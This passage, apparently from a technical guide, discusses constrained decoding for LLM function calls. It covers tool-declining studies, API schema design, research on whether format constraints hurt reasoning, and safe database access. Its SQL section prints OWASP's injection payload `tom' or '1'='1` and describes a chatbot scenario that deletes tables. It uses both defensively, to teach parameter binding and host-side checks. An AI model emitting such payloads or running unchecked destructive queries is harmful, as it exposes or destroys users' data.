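When the constrained 7B model had 32 tokens of reasoning, all its failures were in the arguments, which the constraint didn't cover. Qi argues that inserting the function name as fixed text disturbs what the model writes next. A model gives the same next-token probabilities whether it wrote the preceding tokens or received them, so the cause may be that the inserted text splits into different tokens, or that the model would not have started its JSON there. In some of Qi's examples, the model went on to write stray text where the arguments belonged. Strict mode would have blocked that text, so the gap is weak evidence about constraints that cover the whole call. Qi's scoring also converts values to strings before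 comparing them, so it counts `"2"` as 2 and would miss the type error in Anthropic's example.

None of the final calls used an invented function, but the routing step is not the guarantee against them that Qi claims. The smaller model wrote the name of a nonexistent function in the routing line in one task, and the larger model did so in three. An application can reasonably use both a prompt, which can make that error rare, and a mask on the function name, which can make it impossible.

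### Declining to call

Limiting a model to real function names could make unneeded calls more common, because the model can no longer avoid a call by rambling. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this in August with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Lee used 200 requests from the MetaTool benchmark, pairing each one first with ten tools that included a suitable one, and then with ten unsuitable tools, for which the right answer was `None`. Lee ran both versions in English and again with the requests translated into Korean.

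The prompt always told the model that it could answer `None`. Only the decoding changed:

1. The model wrote freely, up to 256 tokens.
2. The model wrote freely, but the software stopped it at the end of the first line.
3. A grammar allowed only the ten tool names and `None`, also on one line.

Most earlier comparisons had no equivalent of the one-line condition without a grammar. Lee added it because a grammar does two things at once: it limits what the model can write, and it determines where the answer ends. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, between free writing and the grammar:

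| Model and language | Declining when no tool fits | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | -29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | -0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | -26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | -24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | -8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

With the grammar, the models got better at picking a tool but, in four of the six cases, clearly worse at declining to use one, although the grammar always allowed `None`. Whether the grammar helps overall depends on how many requests need a tool. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the smallest model in English benefits only when more than about 63% of requests need one. With equal numbers of both kinds of request, the grammar raised accuracy by an average of 7.7 points across the six cases.

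The small change for the 0.6B model in Korean is the net result of two large ones. Stopping the answer after one line lowered the score on declining by 20 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. For the 4B model, most of the large gain in choosing tools came from the one-line limit, probably because Lee counted an answer that mentioned two tools as wrong, and long answers tend to mention more tools.

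Lee then found that the grammar turned 698 wrong answers from the one-line condition into correct refusals to call a tool. In 545 of these, or 78%, the output in the one-line condition had contained no readable answer. None of the 698 had been a sound decision that the scoring rules rejected on a technicality. Lee concludes that the grammar repairs the model's output but doesn't improve its judgment. That fits most of the cases, but in the other 153 the model had presumably given a readable wrong answer and changed it under the grammar.

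The study tested only small models from one family on one serving system, with tools that take no arguments. The 4B results suggest that larger models may lose much less.

### Real endpoints, wrong requests

Wrong values and unwanted arguments are easier to study with real services, which can have hundreds of operations, each with dozens of parameters. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open models in July on requests to such services. The models wrote JavaScript that sends a web request, so the results don't carry over directly to JSON function calls, but the constraint works the same way. Software converted each service's OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable list of its operations and their parameters, into patterns that blocked any address, method or argument the service didn't define.

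The main test had 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. In the harder version, the model had to find the right operation (an "endpoint") and write the whole request. In the easier one, it received the endpoint and only had to fill in the arguments. Maninger and colleagues also tried retrieval, which searches the specification for the five endpoints that best match the task and adds their documentation to the prompt.

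For whole requests, the models got 13% right on average without help, 22% with retrieval and 28% with the constraint. When the endpoint was given, the constraint raised the average from 26% to 57%, while retrieval made almost no difference. (The averages leave out models that never produced runnable code. The constraint got several of those working, so the groups being compared aren't identical.)

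Without the constraint, 31% of whole requests went to an endpoint that didn't exist. The constraint reduced this to zero for every model, but 72% of the constrained requests were still wrong. About 19% didn't run, and roughly half ran and used only real endpoints and arguments but didn't do the task correctly.

Missing documentation explains only part of this. The retriever included the right endpoint among its five suggestions for 95% of tasks, but the models often misused what they received. Many added unrequested optional parameters. For example, every Asana endpoint accepts `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that makes responses easier to read. The option therefore appeared in all the retrieved Asana documentation, and the models kept including it in their calls. A constraint can't prevent this, because the schema allows the parameter.

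Combining the two methods gave the best single results, up to 67% for whole requests and 73% for arguments alone. On average, adding retrieval to the constraint helped with whole requests but hurt when the endpoint was already known, because the documentation then mostly distracted the models. On a smaller set of 28 tasks from real GitHub projects, models started from a much higher 47% on whole requests. The constraint still helped on average, but 6 of the 23 models that could use it got worse.

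Some rules are written only in descriptive text, so constraining output to the schema does not enforce them. Google Calendar's specification, for example, limits `maxResults` to 250 in a description but sets no machine-readable maximum. A request for 500 results therefore fits the schema but breaks the documented limit.

### Schemas that allow fewer mistakes

A developer can add that maximum to a schema where the provider supports it, and can often go further by choosing fields that leave no room for a contradiction. OpenAI gives the example of a function `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`. Two true-or-false fields have four combinations:

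| `on` | `off` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | switch the light on |
| false | true | switch the light off |
| true | true | contradiction |
| false | false | no instruction |

The schema accepts all four, and strict mode would enforce it perfectly. A single field removes the two useless combinations:

```json
"state": { "type": "string", "enum": ["on", "off"] }
```

The model can still switch the light off when the user wanted it on, but the program that controls the light can now interpret every schema-valid call.

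The same idea works for the travel app. If the flight function has a `one_way` field and a `return_date` field, a call can specify a one-way trip that returns on June 8. The schema can prevent this by dropping `one_way` and using a `null` return date to mean a one-way trip. A return date before the departure date would still pass, because JSON Schema has no standard keyword for comparing two fields, so the host has to check the order of the dates.

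The surest way to keep a model from filling in a wrong value is to leave that argument out of the function. For example, OpenAI recommends that when the user has already selected an order from a menu, `submit_refund()` should take no arguments and the application's code should add the order number. It also recommends merging functions that always run in sequence, so the model can't skip one.

Invented values need a different remedy, since the application doesn't have the information either. Anthropic's sample flight search makes `passengers` optional, and the sample request for flights to Tokyo doesn't mention a number, so Claude can leave the field out. With OpenAI's strict mode, the developer can let the field be `null` instead:

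```json
"passengers": {
  "type": ["integer", "null"],
  "description": "Number of travelers. Use null if the user has not said."
}
```

When the host receives `null`, it can ask the user how many people are traveling. This is better than defaulting to one passenger, which can produce the wrong price, whereas defaulting to celsius does little harm.

A similar way out helps with unneeded calls. Under the `auto` setting, the model can simply answer in text. If the host forces a call, the developer can add a function for requests that nothing else fits:

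```json
{
  "name": "no_suitable_function",
  "description": "Use this when no other function fits the request.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "request": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["request"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

When the host receives this call, it runs nothing and tells the user it can't help with the request. The option lets a model that is forced to make a call answer truthfully when no function fits, instead of naming one that doesn't. But Lee's models often named a tool even though `None` was available. Developers therefore need to test the option on requests where it is the right answer, and on requests where it isn't, to catch a model that uses it too often.

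## The dispute over whether constrained output harms reasoning

Lee's grammar made some small models worse at declining to call a tool. Since 2024, researchers have argued more broadly over whether forcing a model to write in a fixed format makes it worse at solving problems. If it does, a strict function call could contain a wrong value when the same model would have given the right one in plain text.

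### The first experiments

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models reasoning problems and varied the form of the answer. One set of problems was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions in words. Another, Last Letter, asks the model to join the last letters of several names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "nrdn". The models answered in ordinary text, or in JSON because the prompt asked for it, or with JSON mode switched on. These are the scores for three of them:

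| Model and task | Ordinary text | JSON on request | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

The order of the fields is one of several causes of these drops. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in all its Last Letter replies, so it had to answer before working anything out. Strict mode, unlike JSON mode, controls the order of the fields, so a schema with the reasoning field first would have prevented this.

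Replies that failed to parse explain part of the loss for some models. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, and about 60% of its replies failed to parse. But Llama lost 42 points on Last Letter when the prompt asked for JSON, even though fewer than 1% of those replies failed to parse.

A fixed format often helped on classification tasks. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 diseases rose from 41.6% in ordinary text to 84.9% in JSON mode.

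Tam and colleagues, whose study started the dispute, later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs. This was the study's only test of full schema enforcement. On GSM8K, the model scored 94.6% in ordinary text, 87.2% when asked for JSON and 91.7% with the schema enforced. Enforcing the schema also gave better results than asking for JSON on the other two reasoning tasks, but ordinary text scored highest on two of the three tasks.

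### The reply from the Outlines developers

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, the company behind Outlines, objected that the study had compared different prompts as well as different formats. Kurt found a JSON-mode prompt for Llama in the published data that included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name any fields.

Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B again with a prompt that showed the exact JSON object it should write. With this prompt, the model got 73% of the Last Letter questions right when it wrote freely and 77% when Outlines enforced the format. Accuracy was also slightly higher with enforcement on GSM8K (78% against 77%) and on a task about tracking shuffled objects (44% against 41%).

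The Last Letter test has only 150 questions, so four points is six questions. Kurt's schema also allowed only four-letter answers, which rules out some wrong ones. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that enforcement helps, but good evidence that enforcement didn't cause Llama's 62-point loss.

Kurt also showed how much the score depends on the method for finding the answer in each reply. Tam and colleagues had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to do this. On the same set of recorded Llama replies in ordinary text, that method gave a score of 57%, a strict search for the requested wording gave 35%, and a more tolerant search gave 61%.

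### Grammars with no room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that some constraints limit what a model can solve. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it picks each token. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, because each new token adds another pass through the network. A grammar that permits only a final answer prevents the model from writing those steps.

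Banerjee and colleagues use the example of deciding whether any route leads from one point to another on a map of one-way links. If the grammar allows only `0` or `1`, the model has a single step in which to answer. They show that it can then solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the size of the input. Complexity theorists widely believe that the route problem lies outside this class. A suitable model can solve it if it can write out its steps.

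The proof assumes that the set of possible answers is finite and that the network's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. The limit it establishes comes from the short reply rather than the mask, so it would also apply to an unmasked model that replied with a single token.

The remedy is a grammar that allows a stretch of reasoning before an answer in the required form. The CRANE method lets the model reason freely and constrains only the formal expressions it writes. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the price of a vehicle rental with some free hours and a different rate for the first paid hour. With the whole output constrained, it wrote a well-formed formula for the wrong amount. Without a constraint, it reasoned first but made a syntax error. With CRANE, it wrote a well-formed and correct formula. On two sets of symbolic reasoning problems,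 CRANE was up to 10 points more accurate than the alternatives.

### Small models and the "constraint tax"

In May 2026 the dispute reached models small enough to run on a phone. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 simple problems each. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, many replies broke the format. Enforcing a minimal schema for the answer fixed this but lowered the number of right answers:

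| Share of replies | JSON on request | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |

The models lost 8.7 points in the second row but only one in the third, because many of the right answers they gave on request were in a form a program couldn't use. Enforcing the schema made SmolLM2 more accurate and both Qwen models less accurate.

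In a separate test, Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 calendar requests and had it write the arguments for each meeting. The model got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations. For example, one user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the model produced a valid call for 180 minutes.

This result is hard to explain by masking, because all the model's calls were already valid without it. Masking gives the same probabilities as drawing each token from the full set and redrawing whenever the grammar blocks it, so it can change only replies that would otherwise have contained a blocked token. If the grammar had allowed everything the validator accepted, enforcement should have changed almost none of the 200 calls.

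Something else must have differed between the two runs. It could be field order, because a validator accepts fields in any order but many grammars allow only one. It could also be the prompts or the serving software. The test shows that switching on a schema can do serious damage, which gives developers good reason to compare results before and after, but it doesn't show that blocking invalid tokens caused the damage.

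### Why masking can't lower the chance of a permitted answer

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem. Suppose the prompt and the reasoning the model has written are fixed, and let Y* be the correct answer, a sequence of T tokens. Without a constraint, the model writes Y* with probability P(Y*), the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

At each step, masking divides a permitted token's probability by Z_t, the allowed tokens' total. If the constraint permits Y*, multiplying the steps together gives

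P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)

Each Z_t is greater than 0 and at most 1, so their product is also at most 1. Dividing by it can't make the probability smaller:

P_C(Y*) ≥ P(Y*)

The probability rises if the mask blocks at least one token that the model might have picked while generating Y*, and otherwise it stays the same.

In the flight booking for two people, suppose the next token is `2` with probability 0.7, an opening quotation mark with 0.2 and `3` with 0.1. The schema requires an integer, so the mask blocks the quotation mark, and Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, is 0.8. Dividing by Z makes every permitted token more likely, including the wrong ones, so `2` rises to 0.875 and `3` to 0.125.

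The theorem applies only when the prompt and the required output format are the same with and without the constraint, and the constraint permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues broke the last condition in a test where four models had to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". When the software banned those two words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

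The reasoning has to be held fixed because a mask that covers it can block a line of thought that would have led to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues have no general result for masks that cover the reasoning. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3-1.7B's score on GSM8K rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but Qwen3.5-4B's score on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

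### The experiments with matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of the models solved problems, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. For each style of output, the researchers compared constrained and unconstrained replies to the same prompt.

They divided constraints into three types. A format constraint fixes the punctuation and the fields but allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint also restricts the answer using what is known about it. For example, a Last Letter answer for four names must have four letters. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons, as in the "step by step" test. A function schema usually combines the first two. Its braces and field names fix the format, and an `enum` or integer type restricts the answer.

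The table shows Last Letter scores for two styles of reply. In the first, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the second, it reasons in ordinary text and then writes a short JSON answer. Each cell gives three scores, for no constraint, a format constraint, and both format and validity constraints.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% / 1.8% / 2.0% | 53.6% / 53.6% / 71.0% |
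| Gemma 2 9B | 0% / 35.8% / 43.8% | 42.5% / 42.6% / 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% / 75.6% / 79.6% | 72.0% / 72.0% / 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% / 86.7% / 88.9% | 87.6% / 87.6% / 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% / 92.7% / 93.3% | 93.9% / 94.7% / 95.7% |

No score falls as the constraints are added. In the right-hand column, nearly all the gain comes from the validity constraint, and the format constraint makes little difference because the models mostly followed the format without it. One reply correctly listed the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" as o, y, a and a, then gave the answer as "oya". When the answer had to be four letters long, the model wrote "oyaa".

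The zeros in the left-hand column can mislead, because some models wrapped their JSON in the marks that set off a block of code in Markdown, a simple language for formatting text. Most programs could easily strip those marks, but Nguyen and colleagues counted such replies as failures because the prompt hadn't asked for them. Gemma's score on GSM8K rose from 0% to 86.7% under constraints, and only 0.2% of its unconstrained JSON replies had been readable. That gain matters for a program with a strict parser, but it doesn't show that Gemma got better at arithmetic.

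Llama's scores also support part of the original complaint. With both constraints on, it scored 2% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute gaps like this to the prompt and the output style. Qwen3-8B's results fit that explanation, since the format constraint didn't change its score. Llama's results can't show whether the explanation is right, because its 0% for unconstrained JSON may reflect replies the parser couldn't read rather than poor reasoning. On a harder version of the task with eight names, the parser rejected every such reply.

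### The cost of asking and the cost of enforcing

In the August study of declining, Lee quotes an earlier finding that asking a model for JSON lowers accuracy by about 3.9 points and that enforcing the format lowers it by about 1.6 more. This finding seems to contradict the theorem.

The figures come from *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They are averages over JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For JSON alone, the models' average score fell from 61.5% in free text to 56.4% when the prompt asked for JSON, and to 54.3% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement lowered the average by 2.1 points even though it raised the share of valid replies from 65% to 96%.

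Much of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting, so they gave credit for right answers in a broken format and used a second model to judge the mathematics answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for replies in a broken format.

This can reverse a result. Suppose the correct answer is 28, and the model writes `twenty-eight` with probability 0.6, `28` with 0.1 and `30` with 0.3, each as one token. A grammar that allows only digits blocks `twenty-eight`, which leaves `28` with probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 and `30` with 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

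| Scoring rule | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts `twenty-eight` | 70% | 25% |
| Accepts only `28` | 10% | 25% |

The theorem applies to the second row. In the first row, the constraint excludes a text that the scorer counts as correct. The models in Lee and colleagues' study also reasoned inside the constrained format, so their reasoning wasn't fixed. Some of the loss attributed to enforcement may also come from replies ending earlier, an effect that Lee's one-line condition was designed to separate out.

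The stricter scoring rule is usually right for function calling, because the host has to parse a call before it can run it. The more generous rule is informative for developers who can extract the answer from ordinary text, since they can choose whether to constrain the output.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite split on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON made two of three models more accurate and cost the third 3.4 points. Enforcing it cost more:

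| Model | Free text | JSON on request | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

If the last two columns used the same prompt, the redrawing argument implies that at least a quarter of Llama's replies on request contained something the grammar would have blocked. Many of those replies must still have earned credit. Llama writing out its working before the JSON object would fit this pattern, but Verma doesn't identify the cause.

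Verma also tested the same Llama model on simple function calls from BFCL. Without enforcement, the model wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change its accuracy. Qwen3-8B wrote valid calls only 84.5% of the time without enforcement, and enforcement raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. So a model that loses 25 points on mathematics when answering in JSON may lose nothing on the function calls an application needs.

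The newer closed models that Lee and colleagues tested had little trouble with JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text on all three kinds of problem. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when a grammar enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem. Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, did well on the same XML task, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training had focused on JSON.

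### Masking and conditioning on a valid whole

Even when the theorem holds, masking can make a poor choice among the valid answers. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. A has only one valid ending, which follows it with probability 0.1. The only possible ending after B is valid.

Without constraints, the model produces A's valid string with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B's with probability 0.1. The remaining 0.81 is the probability of an invalid string. With masking, the sampler still picks A 90% of the time, as it did with `deg` in the earlier temperature units example. Conditioning on the whole string being valid, as retrying does, instead keeps only the valid strings and divides their probabilities by 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19.

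| | Writing freely | Masking | Conditioning on a valid string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's string | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| B's string | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Invalid strings | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

This agrees with the theorem, because masking doesn't lower the probability of the correct string, whichever string that is. It raises the probability of A's string from 0.09 to 0.90 and leaves B's at 0.10, since the mask blocks nothing on the way to B's. But B's string was slightly more likely than A's before masking, and afterwards A's is nine times as likely as B's. Masking divides each string's probability by the product of the Z values along its own path, which is 1 × 0.1 for A and 1 × 1 for B. Conditioning divides both probabilities by 0.19, which preserves their ratio.

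The distortion can be large even when the model assigns equal probability to every option. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a grammar that allows `00000`, or a `1` followed by any four binary digits, which makes 17 strings. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at every step, each string should have a probability of 1/17, about 6%. With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so `00000` comes out 50% of the time and each of the other strings about 3%.

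Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, proposed correcting this. For each possible next token, their method also considers how likely the model is to finish with a valid text if it continues freely from there. If c(w) is that likelihood for a text w, the corrected probability of the next token v is

P(v | w) × c(wv) / c(w)

In the example, c is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. The two tokens get weights of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by their sum again gives probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53.

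Finding c is hard because a real text can continue in too many ways to count. Park and colleagues estimate it by repeated sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that their algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds invalid continuations. Once a sample has gone down path A, ASAp records that 90% of the probability there leads to invalid output and makes A less likely to be chosen next time. This takes several samples, which a server answering a single request may not have time for.

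Lee and colleagues argue that such corrections can't help much, because enforcement accounts for only a small part of the loss they measured. The example shows a gap in this argument. If B's string is correct, writing freely and masking both succeed 10% of the time, so masking appears to do no harm, but conditioning succeeds 53% of the time. If A's string is correct, however, conditioning lowers the success rate from 90% to 47%. Conditioning restores the model's original relative probabilities for the valid answers, which is useful only if those probabilities are a good guide to the correct answer.

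### Reasoning before the constrained part

Much of the dispute is resolved if the model reasons before the constraint begins. A mask applied to the whole output, including the reasoning, affects how the model solves the problem. If the model has already worked out that the meeting lasts 30 minutes, the mask affects only how it writes the number. The reasoning is then fixed, as the theorem requires, and a clear conclusion makes the right answer very likely even without the mask.

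Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, had the model write an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% with this method and 15.2% with ordinary constrained decoding. The draft makes valid continuations more likely, so the mask removes less probability.

Lee and colleagues also used two requests, one to solve the problem and one to put the answer into the required format. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made them worse for 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before replying improved results for 43 and made them worse for 11. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens and adds a delay that matters for an agent making many calls.

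Another method needs only one request. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called In-Writing, in which the model reasons in free text until it produces a trigger token, and only then does the constraint begin. The October experiments used the end-of-text marker as the trigger, so the software waited until the model was about to end its output and then had it write the JSON answer. This usually added about 5 to 15 tokens. The choice of trigger matters because starting the constraint too early would interrupt the reasoning.

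Commercial services can also separate the two stages. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, the grammar doesn't apply to Claude's thinking, so Claude can reason freely before it writes the constrained part. This means a developer doesn't need to add a reasoning field to every function. Forcing a call removes this benefit because the model then skips its reasoning.

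## A database lookup as typed fields and as raw SQL

A database search function can take its request as separate fields or as one string of text. Both versions can run in strict mode, but strict mode guarantees much more about a request made of separate fields.

OpenAI used separate fields in its launch example for Structured Outputs. The system message gives the date as August 6, 2024, and the user asks for "my orders" from May of the previous year that the shop fulfilled but didn't deliver on time. The model has a function called `query`, and a plausible set of arguments would be:

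```json
{
  "table_name": "orders",
  "columns": ["id", "status", "expected_delivery_date", "delivered_at"],
  "conditions": [
    { "column": "ordered_at", "operator": ">=", "value": "2023-05-01" },
    { "column": "ordered_at", "operator": "<", "value": "2023-06-01" },
    { "column": "status", "operator": "=", "value": "fulfilled" },
    { "column": "delivered_at", "operator": ">",
      "value": { "column_name": "expected_delivery_date" } }
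  ],
  "order_by": "asc"
}
```

The last condition compares two columns, so its value is an object that names the second column. The host translates all this into the database language SQL.

### The same request as one string

The developer could instead let the model write the SQL. The function, here called `run_sql`, then needs only one string argument:

```json
{
  "sql": "SELECT id, status, expected_delivery_date, delivered_at FROM orders WHERE ordered_at >= '2023-05-01' AND ordered_at < '2023-06-01' AND status = 'fulfilled' AND delivered_at > expected_delivery_date ORDER BY ordered_at ASC"
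}
```

Functions like this are common. When OpenAI launched function calling in 2023, its examples included `sql_query(query: string)` alongside the typed function for finding the top customers.

The two calls ask for the same rows, but their schemas permit very different things:

| Request | `query` | `run_sql` |
|---|---|---|
| List late orders from May | yes | yes |
| Count late orders for each month | no | yes |
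| Read the table of customers | no | if the database account may |
| Delete every order | no | if the database account may |

The schema for `query` fixes the table, the columns it can return and the six comparison operators. The schema for `run_sql` requires only a string, so the lookup, `DELETE FROM orders` and `hello` all satisfy it.

Being able to write any SQL condition is sometimes useful. If an order never arrived, its `delivered_at` column is probably empty, and in SQL a comparison with an empty value is never true. The typed call above therefore misses such orders, which are likely to be the ones the customer is angriest about. `query` has no way to test for an empty value, but with `run_sql` the model could add `OR delivered_at IS NULL`.

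A developer can also restrict the SQL that the model writes in the raw version. OpenAI offers custom tools, which take plain text instead of JSON, and lets developers attach a grammar that the text has to follow. A grammar could permit only `SELECT` statements on the `orders` table. OpenAI warns that its service may reject a grammar that is too complex, so the developer would have to choose a small part of SQL, which is a large language.

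The developer can also provide a function that does only this job, such as `find_late_orders(start_date, end_date)`. The developer writes the SQL once, including the rule for orders that never arrived, and the model supplies two dates, but every new kind of question needs a new function.

### Gaps in the typed version

The `query` schema limits the columns that the function returns to a list of seven, but it allows any string for `column_name` and for the `column` inside a condition. A call could therefore filter on a column that the function isn't supposed to reveal. If the table had an internal `fraud_score` column, for example, a call could filter orders by it, and the orders returned would reveal something about their scores.

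The fix is to give both fields the same `enum` as the returned columns.

Text values are also unrestricted. The schema doesn't list the possible values of `status`, so the model guessed `fulfilled` from the user's wording. If the shop's database uses `complete`, the query finds nothing, and the model may tell the customer that none of their orders were late. The schema would also accept `last May` as a date. The developer can list the status values in the function's description, and the host can check that the date field contains a date.

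The schema has a smaller gap in sorting. `order_by` can be `asc` or `desc`, but no field specifies the sort column, so the host has to choose one.

OpenAI's announcement also includes a Python version of the function, which allows the orders, customers and products tables but still has a single list of columns, all of them about orders. A call can therefore combine the customers table with the `delivered_at` column, because the schema checks the table and the columns separately. This would probably cause only a database error, but the model can also query two more tables, which the developer may not have meant to expose.

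### When a value becomes part of the query

An unrestricted text value can do more damage if the host builds its SQL by pasting values between quotation marks. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes security advice for developers, has a textbook example of a harmful value: `tom' or '1'='1`. Suppose it turns up in a condition on a column of customer names:

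```json
{ "column": "customer_name", "operator": "=", "value": "tom' or '1'='1" }
```

This condition is schema-valid, because the value is a string. But after pasting, the query contains this:

```sql
WHERE customer_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The apostrophe after `tom` ends the text, so the database reads the rest as part of the query, which is called SQL injection. Since `'1'='1'` is always true, the condition matches every row in the table.

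Constrained decoding doesn't prevent SQL injection, because an apostrophe is an ordinary character inside a JSON string. A schema could ban apostrophes, but then the lookup couldn't find customers called O'Brien. Pasting their names directly into the SQL fails even without an attacker, because the apostrophe ends the string early and breaks the query.

The remedy is parameter binding. The host writes the query with a question mark in place of each value and passes the values to the database separately. The database then treats each value as data, so it looks for a customer whose name is literally `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody. OWASP strongly discourages the older method of adding special characters to make each value safe to paste, because the rules differ between databases and the method can't stop every injection.

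Table and column names can't be bound as parameters because they have to be in the query itself. OWASP advises checking them against a list of permitted names in the host's own code. This is worth doing even if the schema has an `enum`, since the provider may not have enforced the schema on that call. Operators and the sort direction need the same check.

With both protections, and a condition on the customer that the host adds itself, the late-orders query becomes:

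```sql
SELECT id, status, expected_delivery_date, delivered_at
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = ?
  AND ordered_at >= ?
  AND ordered_at < ?
  AND status = ?
  AND delivered_at > expected_delivery_date
ORDER BY ordered_at ASC
```

The host passes four values with it: 4817 (the customer's number), `2023-05-01`, `2023-06-01` and `fulfilled`. Every column name came from the permitted list.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameter binding for all database operations that involve a model's output. Binding keeps values from being executed as SQL, so it works for `query` but does little for `run_sql`, where the model writes the whole statement. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot for a query that deletes all the tables, and the application runs it without checking it.

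### Four checks before the host runs a call

Because the model only writes the call, the host can check it before anything happens. Suppose the customer sees the list of late orders and asks for a refund on one of them. The model calls `refund_order` with an order number. The host should then check four things:

| Check | Question | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the call fit the schema? | the order number is `"the late one"` |
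| Permission | May this customer act on this order? | the order belongs to somebody else |
| Business rules | Does the shop allow this refund? | the shop has already refunded the order |
| Confirmation | Does the customer want it? | the customer only asked if a refund was possible |

Strict mode does most of the checking in the first row and none in the other three. A call that fails one of those three checks can still match the schema. For example, the same order number may be allowed for one customer and forbidden for another.

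OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* says that the systems behind the model, rather than the model itself, should decide what is allowed. An instruction in the prompt to show customers only their own orders makes that behavior more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Some failures are worth reporting to the model so that it can try again. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a widely used standard that connects models to tools, gives the example of a departure date in the past. The error message states that the date must be in the future and includes today's date. A less detailed message is safer for a failed permission check. If the host replies "order not found" whether the order is missing or belongs to someone else, it doesn't reveal which order numbers exist.

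Confirmation should come last, so that the customer isn't asked to approve a refund that the shop will then refuse. If the customer takes an hour to answer, the host should repeat the middle two checks, because an employee may have issued the refund in the meantime.

### Whose orders

The user asked for "my orders", but OpenAI's `query` function has no field for the customer. This design is good as long as the host adds the customer to the query. If it doesn't, a correct call returns every customer's late orders.

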